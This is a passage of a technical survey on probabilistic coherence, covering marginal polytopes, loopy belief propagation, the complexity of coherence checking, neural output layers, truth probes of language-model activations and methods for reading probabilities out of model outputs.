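Software made of several parts can fail in the same way. Kotawala's *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* studies agents built from several language-model components that each see only part of a problem, and measures the failure as the straight-line distance from the combined probabilities to the nearest coherent set. If three components each report on a different pair of people and give probabilities of (1, 1, 1) that the pairs are apart, the nearest coherent point is (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), about 0.58 away. If the components' claims had no logical bearing on one another, the distance would be 0 for any individually coherent reports.

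### The marginal polytope and the local polytope

Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan set out the geometry of this problem in a 2008 monograph, *Graphical Models, Exponential Families, and Variational Inference*. For the three people, there are six numbers: the probability that each person is in the kitchen, and the probability that both members of each pair are. The world with Ann and Ben in the kitchen and Cara in the garden is the point (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0). The coherent points are the weighted averages of the eight worlds, and together they form the marginal polytope.

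The local polytope contains every point that satisfies the limits on a conjunction for each pair separately. Each pair has two lower limits and two upper limits, so the three pairs give twelve inequalities. Points in the local polytope are called pseudo-marginals. They are probabilities for single variables and small groups of variables that agree where they overlap but may not fit any joint distribution.

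Every joint distribution obeys the pair rules, so the marginal polytope lies inside the local one. For three people, adding four inequalities to the pair rules gives exactly the marginal polytope. One is that the three pairs' probabilities of being apart add up to at most 2. The other three require each pair's probability of being apart to be at most the sum of the other two, because if Ann and Ben are in different rooms, Cara must be apart from one of them.

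Eight of the local polytope's twelve corners are the worlds. At each of the other four, every person has probability 1/2, an odd number of pairs are certain to be apart, and any remaining pairs are certain to be together. No joint distribution can produce these numbers, because going around the triangle would mean changing rooms an odd number of times, which ends in a different room from the starting one. The forecaster's numbers are the corner where all three pairs are apart.

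The marginal polytope is far more complex than the local polytope. If every pair is included, the local polytope for seven people requires 84 inequalities. The marginal polytope requires 16 for three people, 116,764 for six and more than 217 million for seven.

### Fractional answers from linear programs

A linear program finds the highest value of a linear function over a region with flat sides, and at least one corner always attains that value. Suppose we want to place the three people so that as many pairs as possible are apart. The maximum is 2 over the marginal polytope, where the best corner is a world, and 3 over the local polytope, with every person at 1/2.

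This 1/2 means only that the program has not assigned Ann to a room, not that it is a degree of belief. Rounding every 1/2 up doesn't help, because it puts everyone in the kitchen, where no pair is apart. The error grows with the number of people. For ten people, the relaxed program counts all 45 pairs as apart, while the best real arrangement puts five in each room and separates 25.

Fractional solutions can still be useful. In yes-or-no problems whose scores involve at most two variables at a time, the corners of the local polytope use only the values 0, 1/2 and 1 for single variables. Peter Hammer, Pierre Hansen and Bruno Simeone showed in 1984 that whenever the relaxed solution sets variables to 0 or 1, at least one best world has the same values for all of them. A user can fix those variables and search only over the rest.

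### Belief propagation around a loop

Belief propagation, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1982, estimates probabilities in a network of linked variables. For each link, it computes a message consisting of two numbers, which measure how strongly everything on one side of the link favors each value of the variable on the other side. It computes each message from the messages arriving from further back, and repeats this until the numbers stop changing. In a tree, a network without loops, each message covers a separate part of the network and the final probabilities are exact. In a network with loops, a variable's influence can travel around a loop and return to the variable, where it is treated as new evidence.

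Programmers often use the algorithm on such networks anyway, under the name loopy belief propagation. Jonathan Yedidia, William Freeman and Yair Weiss showed that when it converges, its numbers are a stationary point of the Bethe free energy, subject only to the requirement that neighboring groups agree. Physicists had used this free energy as an approximation since the 1930s. Wainwright and Jordan separate the method into two approximations. It replaces the marginal polytope with the local one, and it replaces the true entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, with a formula that is exact only on trees.

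To illustrate with the three people, suppose each pair that is apart multiplies a world's weight by w, where w > 1, so that people tend to avoid one another. The two worlds with everyone together have weight 1, and the other six have weight w². The true probability that Ann and Ben are apart is 2w²/(1 + 3w²). In belief propagation, every message gives kitchen and garden equal weight, so its estimate of this probability depends only on the direct link between Ann and Ben and equals w/(w + 1).

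| w | True probability that a pair is apart | Belief propagation | Belief propagation's total for three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 2.70 |

The estimate leaves out the route through Cara. If Ann avoids Cara and Cara avoids Ben, Ann and Ben tend to end up together, but a message about Cara alone can't represent that. The total is more than 2 when w is above 2, which makes the numbers incoherent, but when w is 1.5 they are coherent and still wrong, so a perfect coherence test would not detect the error. Loopy belief propagation still works very well in some networks, such as those used to decode low-density parity-check codes, where most loops are long.

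### When small groups are enough

If the linked pairs form a tree, local agreement guarantees that a joint distribution exists. For example, if Ann is linked to Ben and Ben to Cara, with no stated probability for Ann and Cara, the formula P(a, b, c) = P(a, b) × P(b, c) / P(b) gives a joint distribution that matches both linked pairs. When each linked pair is certain to be apart, the formula assigns 0.5 to "Ben in the kitchen, the others in the garden" and 0.5 to the reverse. The same construction works on any tree, so the local and marginal polytopes are identical there. The relaxed linear program also reaches the true best score on networks with loops if every link favors being in the same room.

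In other networks, a program can tighten the relaxation by keeping probabilities for larger groups. Keeping one distribution for all three people rules out the impossible triangle, but groups of three or even four aren't always enough. Suppose each pair among five people has probability 2/3 of being apart. Any four of them can satisfy this if they always split two and two between the rooms, with all six such splits equally likely. These four-person distributions also agree wherever they overlap. But five people form ten pairs, so an average of about 6.67 pairs would have to be apart, and no arrangement of five people in two rooms separates more than six.

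The group size that guarantees exactness depends on the network's treewidth, which measures how far the network is from being a tree. Pairs are enough for a tree and triples for a single loop, but a network that links every pair can require a single group containing every variable. For 100 variables there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3,921,225 groups of four, and each variable added to a group doubles its combinations of values. Programs therefore often add only the groups whose rules the current solution breaks.

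### The cost of deciding coherence

George Boole asked which probabilities can occur together in *The Laws of Thought* (1854). Boole's method writes each stated probability as a sum of unknown weights and eliminates the weights, leaving inequalities among the stated numbers. Boole called these inequalities the conditions of possible experience. In the 1980s the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky studied the region they define for all pairs of events and named it the correlation polytope. Pitowsky was interested in quantum mechanics, where the Bell inequalities are faces of such polytopes and experiments violate them. Physicists can't measure all the relevant properties on the same particles, so no record lists values for all of them. By contrast, the locations of Ann, Ben and Cara can all be recorded together, so their probabilities must satisfy the inequalities.

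The general problem, called probabilistic satisfiability, is to decide whether any distribution over worlds gives each formula in a set its assigned probability. George Georgakopoulos, Dimitris Kavvadias and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The result holds even when each formula is an "or" of at most two variables or their negations, although ordinary satisfiability is easy in that case. Pitowsky proved that deciding whether a point lies in the correlation polytope is also NP-complete.

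If a list of k probabilities is coherent, some distribution on at most k + 1 worlds produces all of them, and those worlds and their weights are a short proof that anyone can check. Incoherence is harder to prove. A Dutch book needs only one stake per claim, but checking it means confirming that it makes money in every world, and there may be exponentially many. These are worst-case results. A linear program can directly handle the million or so worlds of twenty independent yes-or-no variables, and methods that add worlds only as they become useful have solved problems with more than a hundred variables.

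A predictive model poses a different problem because it doesn't produce a fixed list. It can compute a probability for any of an enormous number of questions. Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, considers two programs, one that gives the probability of any x given any y and one that gives the probability of any y given any x. The question is whether both could come from one joint distribution. If no probability is zero, they can exactly when every choice of two x values and two y values satisfies

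P(x₁|y₁) P(y₁|x₂) P(x₂|y₂) P(y₂|x₁) = P(y₁|x₁) P(x₁|y₂) P(y₂|x₂) P(x₂|y₁).

A single choice that breaks the equation proves the programs incompatible, but every known method for proving them compatible sometimes has to check exponentially many choices. Emerson proves that deciding whether they are compatible is co-NP-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true under every assignment.

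The proof builds a pair of programs that are incompatible only if a given formula is false under some assignment. Suppose the formula has 20 variables and is false under exactly one assignment. Then only about one choice in 275 billion breaks the equation, so random checks would almost certainly miss it. The incoherence is also tiny, because it only slightly changes one nearly uniform distribution. The theorem therefore shows that exact coherence is hard to certify, which is weaker than showing that large, practical incoherence is hard to find.

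If some probabilities are zero, the numbers can pass all the four-value checks and still have no joint distribution. Emerson gives an example, from earlier work by Barry Arnold and D. V. Gokhale, in which x and y each have three values. Both sides of the equation are always zero, so every check passes. But the two programs also fix the ratio between the probabilities of neighboring combinations of x and y. Following those ratios around a loop of six combinations multiplies the first combination's probability by 1/8, so it would have to be an eighth of itself. Emerson shows that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete when zeros are allowed, which makes it one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, a class that includes every problem in NP and co-NP and probably much harder ones.

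In *How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (2026), Orr Paradise, Oliver Richardson, Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser ask whether someone can verify in polynomial time that a predictor's answers to many conditional-probability questions are consistent with one another. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The work is motivated by a proposal for AI safety that relies on a predictor's honest probabilities of unwanted outcomes.

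An auditor can estimate how often coherence checks fail instead of requiring exact coherence. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how an untrusted model owner can do most of the computation needed to estimate an average over test cases. In one of their protocols, the owner reports a total for the whole sample, then repeatedly splits it into totals for two halves. The auditor secretly picks one case, follows the splits down to it and checks the value there. The owner must commit to both halves before learning which one the auditor will follow, so enough repetitions will probably expose a false total. To distinguish averages that differ by g, the auditor evaluates on the order of 1/g cases instead of 1/g². For a gap of 0.01, that is roughly 100 cases instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

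Couteau and colleagues apply this to properties such as accuracy and calibration, but the average could also be the share of Emerson's four-value checks that fail. A low failure rate would be useful evidence about typical answers, though it would not rule out a rare violation like the one in Emerson's proof.

### Checking a set of AI answers

A set of answers that fails a pairwise test is incoherent, but a set can pass every pairwise test and still be incoherent. This matters when testing language models because testers usually ask about claims one or two at a time, often in separate conversations. The mathematician Ernst Specker described a similar situation in a 1960 parable about a seer with three boxes. Whichever two boxes a suitor opens, one is full and the other empty, and nobody can open all three.

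The same gap exists for true-or-false claims without probabilities. In *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove that for any N of at least 3, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not. The proof uses graph coloring. Suppose N people must each choose one of N − 1 rooms, and for each pair there is a claim that the two are in different rooms. With three people and two rooms, this is the triangle again. With ten people and nine rooms, there are 45 claims, and removing any one makes the other 44 consistent, so only a check of all 45 finds the conflict.

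He and colleagues also consider what to do when a large set of claims fails. Their method, QXR, asks a language model whether a group of claims could all be true, and uses its answers to find and remove conflicts:

- If the whole set fails, QXR splits it in two. If one half fails alone, the search continues there.
- If both halves pass, the conflict must involve claims from both. QXR keeps one half as background while it shrinks the other, then shrinks the first half in the same way.
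- Once it has a conflict in which every claim is necessary, it removes a claim to break the conflict and checks the remaining set again.

With a judge that never makes mistakes, finding a conflict of k claims among N takes on the order of k log N questions. Small conflicts therefore take few questions to find, whereas checking every pair among 30 claims takes 435. The advantage shrinks when a conflict involves most of the set, as in the coloring example. Finding the fewest claims to remove is NP-hard in the worst case, so QXR uses a greedy approximation when several conflicts overlap.

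He and colleagues compared QXR with directly asking the same model to return the largest consistent subset in a single answer. They tested seven models on sets of about 30 claims drawn from two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER. On VitaminC, the direct method kept 74% of the valid claims on average and QXR kept 98%. On FEVER, the averages were 87% and 97%. The direct method mostly failed by deleting far too many claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, kept only 62% of the valid VitaminC claims when asked directly and 96% with QXR.

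QXR didn't improve every result. On VitaminC, a slightly larger share of the claims it kept were invalid for five of the seven models. On FEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 98% of the valid claims when asked directly, but 96% with QXR. In a third test, on retrieved passages that gave conflicting answers to a question, QXR improved the combined score for four of five models but slightly lowered it for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

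These results are good evidence that a model repairs a set of claims better when a procedure first narrows down each conflict. They are much weaker evidence that models can detect conflicts like the triangle, because every contradiction planted in the VitaminC sets was between two claims, so an accurate pairwise check could have found it. A harder test would use sets in which every pair of claims is consistent but many claims taken together are contradictory.

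## Confidence scores from output layers and internal probes

The last step of a neural network, the output layer, turns raw scores, which can be any positive or negative number, into the numbers that people read as probabilities. Some output layers rule out certain kinds of incoherence even in a badly trained network, but with others, coherence depends entirely on training.

### Straight lines, sigmoids and softmax

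The simplest method fits a straight line to outcomes coded 0 or 1, which economists call the linear probability model. Suppose four students study for 0, 1, 2 and 3 hours, and only the last two pass. The line with the smallest squared error is −0.1 + 0.4 × hours. It gives the students probabilities of −0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1, and would give 1.9 to someone who studied for five hours. The predictions are still consistent under negation. The line fitted to failing is 1.1 − 0.4 × hours, so the probabilities of passing and failing add up to 1 for every student. Predictions also add up to 1 across any set of labels of which exactly one applies, as long as every line uses the same inputs.

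A sigmoid converts a raw score z into 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is always between 0 and 1. The raw score is the log-odds of the output p, or log(p/(1 − p)). Networks that can attach several labels to one image usually have a separate sigmoid for each label, and nothing in the layer forces the outputs to be consistent with each other. Raw scores of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "animal" become 0.88 and 0.73, although every dog is an animal and "animal" should therefore be at least as probable as "dog". A photo of a single pet can get 0.7 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat", which add up to 1.3 even though the pet can't be both.

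Training reduces such errors. The usual loss for each label is the logarithmic score, which is proper, so the expected loss is lowest when the network reports the label's true frequency. A network that did this for every label would be coherent. Real networks only approximate those frequencies, and their errors on "dog" can differ from their errors on "animal".

A softmax layer is for questions with several options. It raises e to the power of each option's raw score and divides by the total, so the probabilities always add up to 1, even if none of the options is right. Given a photo of a toaster, a classifier whose only labels are "cat", "dog" and "horse" still divides the full probability among those three. The layer also discards how high the scores are overall, so scores of 5, 4 and 4 give the same probabilities (0.58, 0.21 and 0.21) as scores of −5, −6 and −6. A developer can add "none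 of these" as an option, but then needs training examples that fit none of the others.

A softmax makes the probabilities of the possible answers to one question add up to 1, but it doesn't make the answers to different questions consistent. Suppose a network answers "Is this a dog?" with 0.8 for yes and 0.2 for no, and "Is this something other than a dog?" with 0.4 for yes and 0.6 for no. Exactly one of the two yes answers must be true, so their probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. Language models use a softmax over their whole vocabulary to produce each token, so probabilities taken from the first token of an answer can be inconsistent in the same way.

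### Building a hierarchy into the network

A logic-based training loss discourages violations of a rule but doesn't prevent them, so some developers build the rule into the output layer. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) does this for labels arranged in a hierarchy. The network first scores every label. A final layer, the max constraint module, then replaces each label's score with the highest score among that label and all the labels below it. If "dog" scores 0.88 and "animal" scores 0.73, the module raises "animal" to 0.88. *TLMCM Network for Medical Image Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification* (2023) applies the same module to medical images.

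The network has to be trained with a loss designed for the layer. Suppose a photo shows a cat, and the network gives 0.9 to "dog", 0.2 to "cat" and 0.3 to "animal". The layer raises "animal" to 0.9, which is correct but based on the mistaken "dog" score, so an ordinary loss on "animal" would push the "dog" score even higher. When the modified loss scores a label that applies to the photo, it ignores labels that don't. Only "cat" and "animal" then count toward "animal", the highest score is 0.3, and training raises the network's own score for "animal". *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) warns against changing the layer without also changing how the network is trained.

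If the hierarchy is the only logical relation among the labels, the outputs are fully coherent. If we draw a random number between 0 and 1 and count a label as true when its score is above that number, each label is true with a probability equal to its score, and "animal" is true whenever "dog" is. A single distribution over worlds therefore produces all the scores, so they can't be coherent in pairs but incoherent as a set.

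The scores can still violate other relations. *Label Relation Graphs Enhanced Hierarchical Residual Network for Hierarchical Multi-Granularity Classification* (2022) notes that the method constrains only the relation between parents and children, and proposes graphs that can also represent other relations. If "dog" has 0.5 and "cat" has 0.4, the module may leave "animal" at 0.5, because it again uses the maximum rule for "or", which gives the lowest possible probability. But if the photo shows a single pet, "dog" and "cat" exclude each other, so "animal" must have at least 0.9.

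### What temperature scaling leaves unchanged

Developers often adjust a trained network's confidence with temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same positive constant T. They choose T to improve the fit on examples held back from training. A T above 1 moves yes-or-no probabilities toward 0.5, which helps if the network is overconfident.

Temperature scaling can't make the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1 if they don't already. Two probabilities add up to 1 exactly when their log-odds sum to zero, because the log-odds of 1 − p are the log-odds of p with the sign reversed. Scaling divides both log-odds, a and b, by the temperature T, so their sum becomes (a + b)/T, which is zero only if a + b was already zero. For the dog question, the two "yes" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 have log-odds of 1.39 and −0.41, which sum to 0.98, so no finite temperature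 makes the probabilities add up to 1.

| T | Yes to "a dog" | Yes to "something other than a dog" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 1.02 |

The total approaches 1 at high temperatures only because both answers approach 0.5 and become uninformative. Temperature scaling also can't correct a hierarchy error such as scoring "dog" above "animal", because dividing both scores by the same positive constant doesn't change which is higher.

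### Contrast-Consistent Search

An output layer produces the kind of output the network was trained to give, which for a language model may be a common misconception or an answer that pleases people. Researchers have therefore looked inside the model for signs of whether a statement is true. For each token in a sentence, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses some of these activations to predict whether the sentence is true. Most probes need labeled examples, so they are hard to train on questions whose answers people don't know.

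Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to use coherence instead of labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves don't separate the two. A linear probe with a sigmoid then gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimizes the average of

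(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. If it were the only term, a probe could minimize the loss by outputting 0.5 for every statement. The second term discourages this by adding 0.25 to the loss for (0.5, 0.5) but only 0.01 for (0.9, 0.1).

Burns and colleagues tested their method on six models and ten datasets. Across the five models that had not already trained on most of the datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias toward one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. In one model, a prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy stayed above 80%. These results suggested that a model's activations could hold a correct answer when its output was wrong.

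Even a successful probe of this kind doesn't measure degrees of belief. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that the second term of the loss pushes every answer toward 0 or 1, whatever the evidence. The pair (0.6, 0.4) is coherent but has a loss of 0.16, while (0.99, 0.01) has a loss of 0.0001. The loss isn't a proper scoring rule, because it never compares the answers with the truth.

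For the same reason, the loss doesn't distinguish truth from any other feature that divides questions in two. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has the feature, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, so this probe has the lowest possible loss. The proof shows only that such probes exist. Training might still tend to find truth if truth were the most prominent feature in the activations.

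Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues showed that Contrast-Consistent Search often detects something other than the correct answer. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about movie reviews and gave the prompts to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The method's accuracy on whether the reviews were positive fell to 50%, which is chance, and in many runs it identified the random word with 100% accuracy instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a fictional expert named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. Two standard clustering methods, which have no consistency term, made the same kinds of errors. Much of the original method's success therefore probably came from comparing the two versions of each question, and little came from the coherence requirement.

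### Probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann found an even simpler failure with negation. Using a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, they trained probes on labeled statements and tested them on LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts such as "The earth orbits the sun", but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. When they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%.

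Contrast-Consistent Search did no better on pairs of plain statements and their negations. Its loss was close to zero, but its accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because the tester chooses afterward which side counts as "true". In one layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for plain statements and 0.035 for negated ones, although about half of each group was true. It had mostly learned to detect negation. Because the two averages sum to 1.003, the probe would still score as almost perfectly coherent on a test of complementary pairs.

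A later paper, *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), explains how a probe can do worse than chance. It proposes that truth affects activations along two directions. One, g, separates true from false statements in general. The other, s, also separates them, but it reverses when the statement contains a negation. Truth therefore moves the activation of a plain statement along g + s and that of a negated statement along g − s. A probe that measures along g + s responds to truth in negated statements by (g + s) · (g − s) = |g|² − |s|². If s is longer than g, this is negative, and the probe rates true negated statements below false ones. Training on both kinds of statement makes it possible to isolate g. The resulting classifier told simple true and false statements apart with 94% accuracy.

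A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it is trained on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on plain facts at each layer of a model. From layer 4 onward, the probes separated true from false plain statements almost perfectly, but in layers 4 to 10 they almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. Probes in the middle layers worked well on both kinds of statement. The early-layer failure doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since they probed only layers 52, 56 and 60 of LLaMA's 60 layers.

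*Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction to statements about cities and translations, along with their negations, and tested it on new material. Its AUC, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one, ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 across 15 models. So negation is no longer a general problem for truth probes, at least on simple statements.

But AUC measures only the order of the scores. A probe that gave 0.9 to every true statement and 0.6 to every false one would have a perfect AUC of 1, yet the scores for each statement and its negation would add up to 1.5.

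### When an internal state counts as a belief

Even an accurate probe may not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone whose uncle is always wrong about stocks. This person can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's tips, but the forecasts aren't what the uncle believes, and the uncle invests according to his original tips. Similarly, a probe is trained to predict labels from the model's activations, whether or not the model uses those activations in the same way.

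Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal representation a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy. The decoded answers should mostly be right on settled questions that the model ought to be able to answer.
- Coherence. They should roughly obey the laws of probability, extend to compound claims such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author", and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence.
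- Uniformity. One method of decoding should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use. The model should rely on the representation when it produces its output.

They argue that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. Test questions need undisputed answers, so accuracy on them may not distinguish "true" from "true and easy to check online". Coherence is weaker still, because a representation of what would be true in some other world would pass any coherence test.

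In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested directly whether a model uses a probe's truth direction. They shifted the model's activations along that direction and measured whether the correct continuation of a sentence gained more probability than a random one. In units of the unexplained variation, the effect was 0.44 for their own probe, 0.16 for a common simpler probe, and 0.41 for the *Truth is Universal* probe. The *Truth is Universal* probe classified statements from new subjects less reliably than their own, so a direction can influence a model's output without being an accurate guide to truth.

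### Probing for true, false and neither

Most truth probes have one score that runs from false to true, so they can't separately label claims the model has never encountered. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad created such claims from invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these as true or false. Converting the score to a probability with a sigmoid doesn't solve the problem, because 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain or only that the probe doesn't work on that kind of statement.

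Their alternative trains three probes to detect signs of "true", "false" and "neither", and combines them with a softmax. In 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites. The softmax ensures that the three numbers for one statement add up to 1, but it doesn't ensure that they are consistent with the numbers for another statement.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (September 2026), Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad tested whether such numbers were consistent with each other across statements. They used 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. One probe rated single statements. Another rated sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P was a statement that the first probe had classified as true and x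 was any other statement that it hadn't classified as false. They calibrated both probes on separate examples and tested them on statements about new cities, medicines and words, which produced nearly 30 million pairs of x and P.

The training labels for "Given x, P" followed a three-valued rule in which the conditional is neither true nor false if x is false, and otherwise has the same value as P. Under this rule, one joint distribution can produce all the numbers for a pair exactly when four conditions hold.

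| Condition | Share of pairs that break it, by model and subject |
|---|---|
| "Given x, P" is no more likely to be true than P | 2.1% to 13.4% |
| "Given x, P" is no more likely to be false than P | 45.4% to 93.9% |
| "Given x, P" is at least as likely to be neither as x is to be false | 3.4% to 31.7% |
| "Given x, P" is no more likely to be neither than P being neither and x being false put together | 67.9% to 96.6% |

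For every combination of model and subject, at most 0.206% of pairs met all four conditions. Gemma 7B reached that maximum on word meanings, and in 13 of the 36 combinations no pairs met all four conditions.

The main reason is probably that the selection of statements made the range of passing values very narrow. The first probe had classified P as true, so it usually gave P little chance of being false or neither, and it usually gave x little chance of being false. Suppose P has 0.97 for true, 0.01 for false and 0.02 for neither, and x has a 0.01 chance of being false. Then "Given x, P" can have at most 0.01 for false, and its value for neither must lie between 0.02 and 0.03. In general, the range for neither is only as wide as P's chance of being neither or x's chance of being false, whichever is smaller. If the second probe returns 0.93 for true, 0.03 for false and 0.04 for neither, it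 breaks two of the conditions because its values for false and neither are too high, even though it also gives the claim a high probability of being true.

Dies and colleagues add that reading x first may shift the model's activations toward "neither". The training examples could have the same effect, because they were spread evenly over the nine combinations of values for x and P, five of which make the conditional "neither". Those five combinations should have been much rarer among the test pairs.

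The distance to the nearest coherent set of numbers is more informative than the pass rate. For a typical model, the median adjustment per number was about 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings. Cities came closest to coherence by this measure but had the lowest pass rates, most likely because the probe's confidence in them was so high that the permitted ranges were tiny. These distances cover only one pair at a time, so, as with the three people and two rooms, every pair could be coherent even if no distribution fits them all.

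The conditions are also stricter than ordinary conditional probability in one respect. Learning x can normally make P more probable, but under the first condition "Given x, P" can't have a higher chance of being true than P has alone. This is because the chance that the conditional is true is the chance that P is true and x isn't false, which can't exceed the chance that P is true. Some violations of the first condition may therefore be sensible responses to evidence.

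Some of the measured incoherence may come from the probes rather than the language models. When Dies and colleagues replaced their probe with a simpler one that compares average activations, the same models appeared less coherent.

The researchers wanted these numbers to measure how stable a belief is, which they define as the share of statements x for which "Given x, P" stays above a threshold. They matched pairs of beliefs that had nearly equal probabilities but different stability, then challenged the models with remarks such as "Are you sure about that?" On average, the less stable beliefs changed more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one, so the evidence that stability predicts how a model will respond is suggestive but weak.

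## Reading a probability out of a language model

A probe needs access to a model's activations, which most users don't have. They have to get a probability from the model's output alone, using a method called a readout. Two readouts can give very different probabilities for the same claim in the same model, and one readout's probabilities can be much less coherent than the other's.

### Four readouts and what distorts them

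The first-token probability comes from the scores a model computes just before it starts to answer. Li, He and Li (2026) obtained it from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in *Beyond Calibration*. They told the model to answer each question with only "yes" or "no" and looked up the 100 most probable next tokens. They added up the probabilities of every spelling of "yes", such as "Yes" or "yes" with a space in front, and did the same for "no". The first-token probability is the total for "yes" divided by the combined total for "yes" and "no".

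The division hides any probability that goes to other wordings. Suppose a model gives 0.40 to "yes", 0.30 to "no", 0.20 to "probably" and the rest to other words. The readout is 0.40/0.70 = 0.57, but it would be 0.67 if "probably" counted as a yes. In the Qwen experiment, "yes" and "no" together usually got about 97% of the probability. But on about 30% of questions of the form "Is it either X or Y?", they got less than 80%.

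A bias toward one label can do more damage. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities are 0.7 for a claim and 0.3 for its negation, but it is biased toward the word "no", which lowers the log-odds of every "yes" by 1. The readout then gives 0.46 and 0.14, which add up to only 0.60. A user who treats anything below 0.5 as a no would reject both the claim and its negation. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem if a model is biased toward a letter, such as A.

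A verbalized probability is a number the model writes in its answer. Asking for one works even when the developer doesn't reveal token probabilities, and the model can reason before it answers. But models tend to give certain round numbers. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen for 960 verbalized probabilities, it used only eight values, and 0.95 and 0.05 made up 70% of the answers. Rounding alone can make answers incoherent. If a model rounds to the nearest 0.1, three equally likely outcomes get 0.3 each and add up to 0.9 instead of 1.

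One way to get a finer number is to average the numbers the model might have written, weighting each by its probability. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) gives an example in which the model's next token is "95" with probability 0.803, "90" with probability 0.179, and each of three other numbers with a small probability. The weighted average is 94. This method works only if the model answers with a number immediately, which the smaller models tested in the paper often failed to do.

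A third way to read out a probability is to ask the model the same yes-or-no question many times and count how often it says yes. The answers vary only if the model picks tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1 the model picks each token with the probability it computed, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one. For one-word answers at temperature 1, the frequency of "yes" approaches the first-token probability. Counting is more useful when the model reasons first, because its answer may then depend on which line of reasoning it writes. Temperatures between 0 and 1 exaggerate confidence. At 0.5, for example, a probability of 0.7 becomes a frequency of about 0.84.

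Small samples also make a coherent model look incoherent. Suppose a model outputs "yes" for a claim with probability 0.7 and for its negation with probability 0.3, and a user estimates each probability from 20 samples. The sum of the two estimates will differ from 1 by about 0.12 on average, by chance.

The last readout is the model's rating of its own answer. The model first answers an open question, such as which river runs through Vienna. The user then shows it the question and its answer, "the Danube", and asks whether the answer is correct. The user still has to extract a probability from the reply, using the first token, a written number or repeated samples, so the rating has the same distortions as that method. The model may also rate an answer higher because it has just given it. And if it rates several possible answers separately, the probabilities could add up to more than 1, such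 as 0.7 for the Danube and 0.5 for the Rhine.

### Probabilities of texts and probabilities of claims

A language model's probabilities obey the probability axioms in one narrow sense. The softmax makes the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, and multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text. In theory, the result doesn't depend on the order in which the tokens are predicted. The probability of "heavy rain" is the probability that the first word is "heavy" times the probability that the second is "rain" given that first word. It is also the probability that the second word is "rain" times the probability that the first is "heavy" given that second word.

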